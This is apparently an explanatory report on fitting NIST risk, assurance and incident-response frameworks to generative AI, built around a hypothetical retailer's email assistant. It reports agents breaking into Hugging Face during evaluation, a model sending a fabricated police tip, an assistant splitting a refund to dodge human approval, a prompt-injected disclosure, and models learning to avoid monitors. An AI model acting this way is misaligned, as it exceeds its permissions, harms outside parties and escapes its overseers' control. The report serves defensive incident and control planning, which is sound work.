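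### The official who accepts the risk

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), the current edition of SP 800-37, requires a senior manager called the authorising official to decide whether a system may operate. At CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare health programme, the chief information officer has this job and must determine whether the risks to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation are acceptable. The related entry in the control catalogue, reproduced in ATO Pathways' *CA-6*, describes authorisation as a management decision in which senior officials "explicitly accept the risk".

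The official bases the decision on a package of documents. According to a draft of the previous edition of SP 800-37, available in OWASP's *NIST SP 800-37r1 FPD Appendix F*, the package records the results of the control assessment and gives the official the information needed for a credible decision. A full assurance case can be very long, so Bloomfield and Rushby expect evaluators to summarise it in a short "sentencing statement" explaining why the system is safe, how confident people should be, and how and where they should use it.

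The retailer's director might read that wrong refunds could total up to $10,000 a day, that the assistant makes about ten false promises a day, and that someone who shares an account could learn what another person bought. She can accept these residual risks, refuse them, or accept them on conditions, such as letting the assistant answer 500 emails a day for a month and then deciding again.

Some of the three risks need stronger evidence than others. Bloomfield and Rushby advise considering how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether people could recover from it. The retailer can honour a false promise for about $80 and reverse some wrong refunds, but it can't take back an address once it has been sent to a stranger. The director should therefore require stronger evidence about disclosures than about false promises, even if false promises cost the retailer more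 each year.

The main advantage of naming one official is accountability. If nobody has to sign, an organisation can accept a risk just by launching, and each department can later say that another one approved it. NIST also holds people responsible for controls that a system inherits, so the retailer's director is accountable for relying on the developer's security even though she doesn't run it.

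But official approval doesn't make weak evidence stronger. ATO Pathways notes that authorising officials also oversee budgets, so the director can pay for a better control, but she may also have promised the board the savings from launching.

### What engineers of critical systems ask about AI

Bloomfield and Rushby have worked for decades on systems whose failure could kill people, such as flight controls, and were among the first to propose structured safety cases. In their 2024 paper, written for a conference on AI developers' safety frameworks, they say AI assurance could address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques, or fail to explain its claims to the public. They organise their advice around four questions.

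The first question is "What is the system?" Hazards lie in a system's surroundings, so nobody can judge whether a system is safe without knowing where people will use it. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it doesn't certify software separately from the aircraft it helps fly. By the same reasoning, an assessor could approve the retailer's assistant but not the model inside it.

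The second is "How good does it have to be?" Bloomfield and Rushby call this a social and political question whose answer depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They say people seem to tolerate deaths in cars more readily than deaths in aircraft. They also criticise the commitments AI companies made in Seoul for concentrating on catastrophic misuse of future systems. They want developers to examine typical uses as well as the worst ones, because everyday mistakes can become intolerable when a widely used model repeats them on a vast scale.

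The third question is how the stakes should affect development. Engineers can't meet aviation's one-in-a-billion limit by working harder with everyday methods. If they can't properly assure a component, they add a guard, a simpler component that they can assure, to check its behaviour. The retailer's check on outgoing emails is a modest example. Engineers could instead add a second, independently developed component and compare the results. Bloomfield and Rushby think this probably makes a system considerably safer but doesn't add as much confidence, because nobody can assume that the two components fail independently.

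To answer the last question, "How much should we trust it?", assessors need to judge how safe the system is and how sure they are of that judgement. For example, they might be 95% sure that there will be less than one disclosure a year. Assessors who say they are 95% sure should expect to be wrong one time in twenty.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the usual engineering process in eight steps. When a system is built on a bought model, different people are responsible for different steps.

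| Step | At the retailer | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the surroundings | Customers, clerks, the bank, likely attackers | The retailer |
| 2. State what the system should do | Answer emails about orders and pay refunds | The retailer |
| 3. Find the hazards | The results of STPA and the attack lists | The retailer |
| 4. Write safety requirements | No disclosures, and limits on refunds | The retailer |
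| 5. Validate those requirements | Notice the couple who share an account | The retailer, with outside help |
| 6. Specify how the system works | The design of the lookup and the model | The retailer for its own code; nobody in full for the model |
| 7. Build and verify it | Code review and tests | The same |
| 8. Make the assurance case | The four sub-claims | The retailer, using some of the developer's evidence |

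The developer can't complete the first five steps, because it doesn't know what every buyer will do with the model. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want safety frameworks to involve the companies that build applications. They also want frameworks to plan for recovery after something goes wrong. They found no mention of guards or of requirements derived from specific hazards in the corporate and national frameworks they examined. Those frameworks relied on weak evidence such as red-teaming, and on adjusting the model itself, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They name Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposed family of approaches, as an exception, but it addresses only three of the eight steps.

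Their advice is persuasive for the retailer but harder to apply to a general-purpose model. A guard needs something it can check, and the outgoing check can compare an address with the database. A guard against false promises, or against help with a weapon, would have to interpret language, so it would probably be another model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recognise a similar problem with self-driving cars, whose guards may need AI to detect other vehicles. They describe a spectrum between relying on guards and relying on the AI itself, and prefer guards wherever possible. They also accept that recovery can't be the main strategy where a failure would be irreversible.

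The frameworks they examined date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have published many more since. They also recommend Assurance 2.0, a method for writing assurance cases that they developed themselves, though their criticism of black-box testing doesn't depend on it.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They call the debate about safety cases for frontier AI nascent. Published reviews of finished cases seem scarce. The closest example may be Mylius's use of STPA to examine a published sketch of a safety argument.

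Some developers now have to judge safety evidence before deployment, when deciding whether to continue training. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. In September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. This requirement would apply earlier than the risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which cover models OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

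A safety case for training would have the same uneven support as the retailer's. Engineers can examine the network restrictions around the training computers much as they would examine the lookup code, although the August incident suggests that such restrictions need testing too. The claim about the model is harder to support, because the final model doesn't exist yet and tests of an earlier version can't establish what it will be able to do. The developer would have to pause training at set points, test the model again and decide whether the case still holds. The usefulness of these checks would depend heavily on who could reject a case and on what grounds.

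### When an update voids the evidence

Suppose the developer replaces the model in March. The retailer ran its 5,000 tests on the old version, so the fourth sub-claim no longer has any direct evidence. The first two sub-claims are about the retailer's own code and are as well supported as before. The third might no longer hold, because if the new version retains information from earlier conversations, it could obtain one customer's details from another customer's email, and the restricted lookup wouldn't prevent that.

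Ross and colleagues expect engineers to analyse how each change affects security and to maintain the assurance case throughout the system's life. But it seems reasonable to ask the director for a new decision only when a change breaks an assumption she relied on or adds to the risk she accepted. If she had to authorise every small correction, she might soon start approving them without reading them.

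| Change | Evidence to renew | New decision by the director? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a new version | All tests of the model, and the check for new features | Yes, if results are worse or the model has new features |
| An employee rewords the model's instructions | All tests of the model | Only if results are worse |
| The assistant gains a tool, such as access to customers' loyalty accounts | The hazard analysis and every affected sub-claim | Yes |
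| A programmer changes the lookup code | The code review and the 1,000 requests | Only if the restriction becomes weaker |
| Someone discloses an address or publishes a new attack that works | The assumption behind the sub-claim that failed | Yes |
| Six months pass with none of these | The list of assumptions | A short review |

OpenAI's published commitments have similar triggers. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company must revise its model reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. For its most capable models, it also checks at least every six months whether the reports need updating. These reports could help the retailer, but the retailer would still have to repeat its own tests.

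The retailer also needs to notice changes that nobody announces. It could send the same 50 test emails every night and compare the results, though random variation between replies would cause some false alarms. Bloomfield and Rushby think software could do more to update cases, and they report that some early-stage tools for this exist. Someone still has to judge whether a test is the right one, even if software can rerun it and replace the old number.

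If the developer can change the model without notice, the director should sign only if she would still find the case convincing without the fourth sub-claim. She probably would if the case were about disclosures. A case about false promises would lose most of its support, so the retailer would need to keep reviewing samples of replies for as long as it used the assistant.

### Who writes the case and who checks it

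Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance. The people who know the assistant best have spent months building it and want it to succeed, so they will tend to look for evidence that it is safe and stop once they have enough to fill the table.

One remedy is to have somebody argue the opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend counter-cases, which use the same kind of structured argument to support a negative claim. At the retailer, an employee from another department could spend a week trying to show that the assistant discloses customers' records. This person would have a reason to ask what happens when two people share an account.

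An outside reviewer has less to lose than the developer if the launch is late. Critical industries require more independence between developers and verifiers as the stakes rise. Blockport reports that OpenAI uses outside specialists and independent evaluators to test its safeguards. But the developer often chooses the reviewers, pays them and decides what they can see. A reviewer with two weeks and a written summary can check whether the argument is logical, but may not discover that the lookup code in the summary differs from the code on the server. Reviewers with the same training as the authors may also miss the same hazards. A security firm would probably examine the database thoroughly but might miss the shared account, which someone who works at a women's refuge might find within minutes.

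The retailer could afford both if it kept the security firm's job small. The firm should have access to the running system rather than a description of it. The refuge worker should see the requirements before anyone writes the code. Neither can accept the residual risk on the director's behalf. If they still disagree with her engineers on launch day, she should read both arguments before she signs.

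## Responding when the AI system itself causes the incident

Even if the director is right to sign, the assistant will sooner or later do something nobody wanted. The retailer will have to work out what happened, stop it, help the people it affected and decide when to switch the assistant back on. Security teams call this incident response, and NIST's guide to it is SP 800-61. The guide works well for attacks on a system but needs more interpretation when the system itself causes the damage.

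### Incident response under SP 800-61

The 2012 edition of NIST's incident response guidance described a cycle in which a specialist team prepared for incidents, detected and analysed them, contained them, recovered, and then reviewed what it had learned. Response and recovery usually took a day or two at the time. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), notes that recovery now often takes weeks or months, and therefore spreads the work across the whole organisation using the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The govern, identify and protect functions cover preparation, while detect, respond and recover cover the incident itself. Staff should often share lessons as soon as they learn them instead of saving them for a final review.

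When a report comes in, responders check that an incident has happened and estimate how bad it is. They deal with the most urgent incidents first. They then contain each incident so that it can't spread, remove its causes (a stolen password, say), and restore the system from copies they have checked for tampering. Throughout, they keep evidence and record their own actions. Some of these aims conflict. If responders watch an intruder for another day, they may learn how the intruder got in, but the intruder may also reach more systems.

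Nelson and colleagues use the US legal definition of an incident. An incident either endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority, or breaks (or is about to break) a law, security policy or acceptable use policy. The part about policies is broad enough to cover incidents without an intruder. But all seven of their examples involve an attacker, such as one who floods a website with requests or holds files to ransom. Someone who plans from those examples will think of the organisation's systems as the target.

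### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary cybersecurity incident with an intruder to shut out, but for OpenAI the intruder was its own system. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to take it seriously when an outsider claims that one of their systems is attacking it. They may have been thinking of a computer that criminals had taken over, but no criminals were involved in this case. An agent acting on its own also fits poorly among the threat sources in SP 800-30, because it is neither a hostile person nor an employee making a mistake, and it can act this way without any equipment failing.

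*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop on AI incidents two months before the attack, listed three roles that AI can play in an incident. AI can be the target, it can deceive people for an attacker sending phishing emails or a defender running a decoy, or it can amplify either side's efforts. In each role, the AI is either attacked or used by someone, so the list has no obvious place for the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

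Other developers have had similar incidents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, and none of those parties, which include Hugging Face, was training or evaluating an agent when it was affected. The author's own tally is more than 80 incidents. The article is an opinion piece by a co-founder of a security company, which has an interest in the problem looking large, but even the lower count suggests that Hugging Face wasn't an isolated case.

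### Control incidents and near-misses

NIST has since published advice on such incidents with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (16 October 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

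NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures set by the operator. The definition covers only measures that set the agent's task or ensure human oversight, whether explicit or implicit. According to a legal analysis in the National Law Review, the agencies' examples include making unauthorised payments and contacting outsiders without permission. A near-miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

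An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. If a hidden line in an email makes the retailer's assistant disclose an address, the disclosure isn't a control incident, because the attacker instructed it. The same applies if someone deliberately planted a backdoor in the model. This exclusion makes sense for studying how often agents exceed their instructions unprompted, because including prompt injections would distort the count.

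SP 800-61 excludes harm that an agent causes without an injected instruction, but this distinction is less helpful during an incident. Responders can't rule out a hidden instruction until they have read everything the agent read, which could take days. They have to stop the agent and save the evidence before they know which kind of incident it is. A TechRadar article calls the exclusion a blind spot, which is fair from a victim's point of view, though SP 800-61 still covers injected actions.

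An operator's instructions can be ambiguous. According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. If a model is told to attack a simulated company and attacks a real one instead, it has followed an order to attack, but nobody ordered it to attack that company. Careful investigators could disagree about whether the model acted without instructions.

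### The ten practices by stage

| Stage | Key practices | What the retailer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond | Limit lookups and refunds, and practise switching the assistant off |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and secure the monitors | Set an alarm for unusual lookups and keep it out of the assistant's reach |
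| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Reduce and shut down unwanted activity | Save emails, lookups and replies, and withdraw the assistant's access |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Show that the new controls would have stopped the incident |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | Tell the customers, the developer and any regulator the law specifies |

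Anyone who has used SP 800-53 would recognise much of the preparation stage, including least privilege and a strict list of permitted network connections. The main difference is that the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", as quoted in The National Law Review. Organisations should also assess the risks before training, evaluation or deployment, and start only if senior leaders are satisfied. One assessment can cover several runs. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies recommend testing the controls with both people and AI systems, but using AI systems only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems.

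To detect when an agent departs from its task, an organisation must first define what the agent may do. It should then monitor the model, the software around it, the computers and the network. It can also place "canaries", which raise an alarm if an agent goes where it shouldn't. Agents must not be able to interfere with the monitors or logs. If a retailer uses a second language model to monitor its assistant, it must protect the monitor from prompt injection too, because the assistant's output could contain an attack. Detection can be very slow without good monitoring. TechRadar reports that a fabricated tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days.

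Developers should preserve the model's weights (the numerical settings it learned in training), the test environment, and time-stamped logs that nobody can alter undetected. They should also keep records of actions that the controls blocked, which can show what the agent was attempting. The affected agents should stop automatically, and similar ones should pause because they may have the same fault. People should verify the key facts, and any AI used to cross-check the evidence should come from a different model family.

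To **recover**, operators rebuild the system from verified copies and confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting it. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. Someone then records the decision to restart and the remaining risk. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. For example, penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it could train the model to avoid the monitor.

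**Report.** Reporting continues throughout the incident. Operators notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it used to reach its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. After making any reports the law requires, operators can voluntarily tell NIST and NSA about control incidents and near-misses. These reports should explain what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it compromised. Companies do not always notify affected parties promptly. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach that affected the country's Medicare portal.

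All ten practices are voluntary. The agencies drew on existing security guidance and NIST's experience testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. That is a reasonable basis for advice, but the practices are only weeks old and have not yet been shown to prevent incidents or limit the damage. The National Law Review still expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

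### NIST's plans for SP 800-61

NIST published the findings of its May workshop as Internal Report (IR) 8621. According to MeriTalk, the report warns that response life cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

Several of the workshop's findings help explain the warning. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, conventional monitoring of networks, devices and logins may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that can use several services, so responders may need to revoke its permissions instead. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because a model's outputs vary. MeriTalk adds that agents may act faster than people can respond, and that the prompts and outputs investigators need may contain sensitive information.

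Parts of SP 800-61 still apply despite these findings, because responders to an AI incident still have to decide what is urgent, contain the damage, notify people and check the system before restarting it. The main difficulties are recognising the incident, finding its cause and knowing what to disconnect.

NIST is considering two parts for the next version of the guidance. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, while a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed a similar split in *AI Incident Management*, separating attacks on an AI system (the AI as object) from incidents in which its use or failure causes harm (the AI as subject). Prompt injection is an attack, and hallucination (a model stating something false) is a malfunction.

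Part B is the less certain half, but it may cover more incidents. At the same workshop, In-Q-Tel (2026), a US investment organisation, presented its 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents, most of which involved no attacker. The analysis predates most generative products, so the proportion may have changed. Even so, a retailer with an email assistant will probably see many more false answers than attacks.

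Some cases will be hard to assign to just one part. Sean McGregor argued at the workshop that misuse is a security incident if the model was supposed to refuse the request. On that view, a jailbreak could belong in both Part A and Part B. NIST hasn't set deadlines for either part.

### Japan's approach

Japan's AI Safety Institute has written its own approach to AI incident response, called AI-IRS. Like Nelson and colleagues, it assumes that incidents are inevitable, but it concludes that SP 800-61 and similar frameworks don't adequately address AI systems whose reasons nobody can observe or whose abnormal behaviour nobody can control. An organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than it needs to.

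Japan AISI therefore adds two criteria for evaluating an AI system. Observability is whether people can see what the system is doing, and controllability is whether they can contain it. These overlap with the detect and respond stages of the Key Practices, but the audience is different. Japan AISI writes for organisations that deploy and operate AI systems, including their senior managers and response teams, so its approach fits the retailer better. But it describes its summary as an outline of perspectives rather than a list of best practices, so the retailer would still need the American documents for detailed steps.

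### Classifying incidents at the retailer

The retailer's response team can test these definitions on three invented events. In the first, a hidden instruction makes the assistant disclose a customer's purchases to her neighbour. In the second, the assistant falsely promises free installation to 800 customers without any prompting. In the third, it tries to split a $600 refund into three $200 payments so that no employee has to approve it, although nobody suggested this.

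| Event | SP 800-61 | Raunak and Cihon's categories | Key Practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected disclosure | Cybersecurity incident | Attack on an AI system | Outside the definition, because an attacker instructed the assistant |
| False promise | Probably outside the definition, unless it breaks a security policy | Malfunction | Probably outside the definition |
| Split refund | Incident if it violates a security policy | Malfunction | Control incident, or a near-miss if the software blocks it |

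The false promise is the hardest to classify. No one told the assistant to make it, but the assistant was doing its assigned job badly and didn't evade a limit or an employee's approval. The retailer could argue that its rule against unsupported promises defines the assistant's task, in which case the promise might count as a control incident. Raunak and Cihon's category fits better. However, they suggest concentrating on harm to national security and public safety, and a false promise of free installation threatens neither, so the retailer would itself have to adapt their advice.

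The split refund is the only clear candidate for a control incident, because the approval limit exists to ensure human oversight. The retailer's payment software adds up the refunds on each order, so it would reject the second payment. The retailer should still investigate this as a near miss, since another limit might not be enforced as well.

### The injected disclosure

The disclosure began with a change meant to reduce the number of emails from gift recipients that employees had to handle. A programmer let the retailer's assistant open any order delivered to the sender's home, but the code ignored flat numbers. A man in a block of 40 flats wrote about a parcel and hid a line in his email telling the assistant to list everything a woman upstairs had ordered. The list included a cot, and she hadn't told anyone that she was pregnant. The check on outgoing emails let the reply through because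 it found no address or telephone number. The retailer learned of the disclosure only when the woman complained after the man congratulated her.

The retailer keeps the man's email exactly as it arrived, including text a person wouldn't see. It also saves everything else the model received, the reply, and the versions of the model, its instructions and the lookup code. Investigators use the database's log rather than the assistant's explanation to find out which orders the assistant opened. The log shows 26 lookups of orders at other people's flats since the change, and nine of the replies disclosed something. These records are private, so only the investigators can access them.

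The retailer then withdraws the assistant's permission to open gift orders, and employees answer those emails again. The assistant can continue its other work, because the log shows that all the disclosures came from one kind of lookup. Without the log, the retailer might have had to shut down the whole assistant, the excessive suspension that Japan AISI warns about. The retailer also tells the customers whose purchases the assistant disclosed, and checks whether the law requires it to notify a regulator.

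To restore the service, the programmer changes the software so that it opens a gift order only if the sender supplies a long random code printed on the slip in the parcel. Testers replay the man's email and request 1,000 orders delivered to neighbouring flats, and the database must refuse every request. They also confirm that the alarm for unusual lookups and the off switch work. The model may still follow the hidden line, but it will have nothing to disclose. The director must authorise the assistant again because the restriction she relied on failed.

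### The promise of free installation

In the second case, the assistant made an error without being attacked. On a Monday, the developer released a new version of the model, and the assistant began telling customers who asked about dishwashers and washing machines that the retailer would install them for free. About 200 customers a day received this promise. The retailer's nightly tests didn't catch the error because none of the 50 emails included a question about installation. Employees found it on Friday morning, when they read the week's sample of 1,000 replies. By then, 800 customers had received the promise in writing.

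The retailer could have found the problem sooner with the same amount of reading. If employees had read 143 randomly chosen replies each day, they would have had about a 94% chance of seeing at least one of the promises in Monday's replies (1 − 0.98¹⁴³).

The investigators save the 800 emails and replies, the installation policy in force that week, and a record of when the model changed. They then send 50 of the emails ten times each to the old and new versions, because replies to the same email may differ and a single repeat can't establish the cause. If only the new version makes the promise, the update is the likely cause. But the retailer doesn't have a copy of either version, so it can run this comparison only if the developer still offers the old one. Workshop participants wanted stronger contract terms on suppliers' responsibilities after an incident, and a term guaranteeing access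 to old versions would be useful.

The retailer goes back to the old version if it can. Otherwise, employees answer questions about installation and the assistant answers the rest. Since the update may have caused other false promises, employees first read an extra sample of replies on every subject. The retailer also writes to all 800 customers to correct the mistake. If 150 of them have already bought an appliance and installation costs $120, honouring the promise costs $18,000.

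Before the assistant answers installation questions again, testers run the 800 emails through the corrected version. Even if none of the replies contains a false promise, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, or roughly five false promises a week at 200 questions a day. The retailer can do better by having ordinary code insert the installation terms into each reply. The director should also require daily sampling before she approves the restart, because the next policy the assistant invents may well concern something nobody thought to test.

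## Which generative-model risks the frameworks cover

The retailer's response team could easily classify a hidden instruction under NIST's incident guidance, but a false promise of free installation didn't fit well anywhere in it. One proposal for deciding beforehand which risks the security methods suit is to assume that they suit every AI risk until somebody shows otherwise. In 2021, when NIST was planning its AI framework, Andrew Grotto, Gregory Falco and Iliana Maifeld-Carucci urged it to adopt a "rebuttable presumption" that AI risks are extensions of the risks of other technology, according to Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021). Grotto, a research fellow at Stanford, had been the White House's senior director of cybersecurity policy.

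Anyone who wants to rebut the presumption for a particular risk needs some way of doing so. Four questions go a fairly long way.

### A coverage check

1. Is there an identifiable asset with an owner?
2. Can an analyst describe the harmful event in advance?
3. Can a tester check a requirement that addresses it?
4. Does the organisation doing the assessment control the cause?

The borrowed method requires a "yes" to each of these questions at some stage. If an asset has no owner, nobody has the authority to decide how much loss is acceptable. An analyst can't rate an event that nobody has described, and an assurance case needs tested requirements. An assessor who doesn't control the cause can only limit the effects or hope that someone else acts.

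The Generative AI Profile, formally NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), defines twelve risks that generative models create or make worse. The table below applies the four questions to each risk from the retailer's position. A risk fits well if no answer is "no" and at most one is "partly", and it fits poorly if any answer is "no". The remaining risks fit only within a defined use, where the retailer has settled what the assistant is for and what counts as a good reply. NIST wrote the definitions, but the questions, answers and scoring rule are editorial judgements, and a reader could reasonably change several of them.

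| Risk | Asset and owner? | Event known in advance? | Testable? | Cause controlled? | Fit, and main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Poor: anyone could be a victim, and the retailer can't change what the model knows |
| Confabulation (confident false output) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Defined use: written policies show which replies are false |
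| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Defined use: honest emails about orders rarely call for it |
| Data privacy | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Defined use: the retailer can protect its own records but not personal details in the training data |
| Environmental impacts | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Poor: nobody owns the climate |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation (outputs that are too alike) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Defined use: testers can compare refunds between groups of customers |
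| Human-AI configuration (people trust the system too much or too little, or become attached to it) | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Defined use: the retailer can test its employees but hardly its customers |
| Information integrity (damage to the wider information environment) | No | Partly | No | No | Poor: the loss is shared by everyone and has many causes |
| Information security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Good: this is what the frameworks were written for |
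| Intellectual property | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Defined use: testers can find copied text, but courts decide what is fair use |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Defined use: an assistant that only writes text can't produce abusive images |
| Value chain and component integration (unvetted or untraceable parts from suppliers) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Defined use: a contract can require notice of changes |

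A risk can be important even if the frameworks fit it poorly. NIST cites an estimate that the carbon emissions from training one language model can equal those of flying from New York to San Francisco and back 300 times, and says there is no agreed method for estimating such impacts. An energy specialist would help more with this risk than a security analyst.

Some of the questions answered "partly" are disputed. To test for bias, the retailer could send the assistant 1,000 valid complaints, half in fluent English and half with mistakes typical of someone writing in a second language. Suppose it pays 90% of the first group and 84% of the second, while human clerks used to pay 88% and 80%. Both groups now do better, and the gap has narrowed from eight percentage points to six. NIST admits that people can disagree about the right baseline for such a comparison. Its own examples are cases where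 an AI system leaves someone worse off than they would be without one. By that standard the retailer has caused no harm, though a customer in the second group might disagree.

The list is also incomplete. In 2024, NIST limited it to risks with existing evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. None of the twelve definitions mentions an agent exceeding its instructions, behavior that several developers have since reported.

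### Information security fits well

NIST divides information security into two risks. AI systems give attackers a new target, and they can also help attackers break into other systems.

The retailer can answer nearly all the questions about attacks on the assistant. The order database has an owner and a value. Analysts can describe most attacks in advance because NIST maintains a catalogue of them, and NIST's new draft includes a glossary to give engineers shared terms. Testers can request a stranger's order and check whether the database blocks the request. The one question the retailer can only partly answer concerns causes inside the developer's company, such as poisoned training data.

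The retailer can't stop criminals from using AI to write phishing emails, but it can protect employees' passwords without knowing who or what wrote an email. Suppose AI raises the number of phishing emails from 20 a month to 200, and employees fall for 1% of them. The retailer should then expect two stolen passwords a month instead of one every five months. If it requires a code from the employee's phone, and this stops 95% of thieves from logging in, about one a year will still succeed. The likelihood rating goes up, but the retailer can use the same method and controls as before.

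### Confabulation fits within a defined use

NIST describes confabulation, more commonly called "hallucination", as a natural result of how generative models work. Text that resembles a model's training data is often true, because people write many true things, but it can also be false. Some people who commented on the profile disliked the word "hallucination" because it suggests a human mind.

The retailer can treat confabulation much like any other defect. The asset is the money a customer spends because of a reply. The event is a reply that states a term the written policy doesn't contain. The retailer already tests the requirement with its weekly sample of replies.

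A general chatbot built on the same model answers questions about medieval history, tax and the safe dose of a medicine. Its operator has no single document to compare the answers with, and the loss depends on who believes them. The operator would learn very little from an average error rate. Suppose 96% of questions are easy and the model gets one in 10,000 of them wrong, while 4% are about medicines and it gets one in 40 wrong. The overall rate is about one in 900, which seems low, but more than nine-tenths of the errors are about medicines. NIST describes confabulation as particularly likely in long, open-ended answers and on subjects that need expertise or context, both of which are common for this chatbot.

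A false answer does harm when somebody acts on it, and a confident tone adds to the danger. NIST warns that a model may also invent citations or reasoning to support a false answer. The retailer can link each answer to the relevant policy page so a careful customer can check it. The chatbot's operator can also link to sources, but someone worried about a sick child at night may not read them.

### Help with dangerous weapons fits poorly

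The retailer has little to assess here beyond whether its assistant stays on the subject of orders. The developer is better placed to make the assessment, but even it can only partly answer the four questions.

The asset is human life, but the people at risk never agreed to a risk tolerance. The event is hard to describe because the developer needs to know what currently stops people from making such weapons. NIST says the effect of generative AI depends on which barriers matter most and how well a model helps people overcome them. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of finding the right information and then a 2% chance of managing the laboratory work, for an overall chance of 1%. A model that made finding the information certain would raise the overall chance to 2%, while one that instead raised the chance of managing the laboratory work to 20% would raise it to 10%. Two developers who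 disagree about which barrier matters could therefore reach very different conclusions about the same model.

Testing is limited because nobody can responsibly run the whole experiment. Evaluators instead ask the model questions, set harmless laboratory tasks, or compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. In 2024, NIST cited studies in which language models gave "minimal assistance" beyond a search engine. The models tested are now more than two years old, so the results can't support a claim about current ones. NIST also distinguished language models from specialised biological design tools, which might help with designs that a language model couldn't produce.

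The developer controls the model but not the attacker, the materials or the other models an attacker might use. Security practice still helps with part of the problem, because the developer can protect the model from theft, restrict who may use it for biology and keep logs. These measures are worth having, but they don't show how dangerous the model would be if they failed.

### Damage to the information environment fits worse

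In 2023, a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread online and briefly pushed down the stock market. An analyst could have described that event in advance, and the investors who lost money could identify their losses. NIST is also concerned that false material gradually erodes trust in true evidence.

A retailer might face both kinds of risk when a customer sends a photograph of a dishwasher with a cracked door and asks for a refund. If the photograph is AI-generated, this is ordinary fraud, and the retailer can ask for the dishwasher back. But once employees have seen a few fakes, they start to doubt genuine photographs, and honest customers have to work harder to be believed. The retailer can record its losses from fraud, but nobody records the harm to honest customers, which also comes from thousands of fakes made with many different models.

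It's hard to see how a requirement to protect public trust in photographs could be tested. Testers could check a developer's promise that its model will refuse 99% of requests for fake news photographs, but not whether those refusals make the public trust photographs more. People whom the model refuses may also use another model.

The working group behind the profile made content provenance (records of where content came from) one of its four main subjects. These records help when the maker attaches them and the viewer checks for them, but a forger can leave them out. Official US guidance on forged content may also shrink if NIST removes misinformation from the AI RMF as instructed.

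### Which capabilities a model has

The retailer could complete every table and form described so far and still know very little about the model itself, because the frameworks have places to record what a model can do but no method for finding out.

Capability evaluators give a model a set of tasks, often with tools such as a web browser, and count how many it completes. A completed task shows that the model has the capability, at least under those conditions, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators used the wrong prompt or tool. So evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous capability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one.

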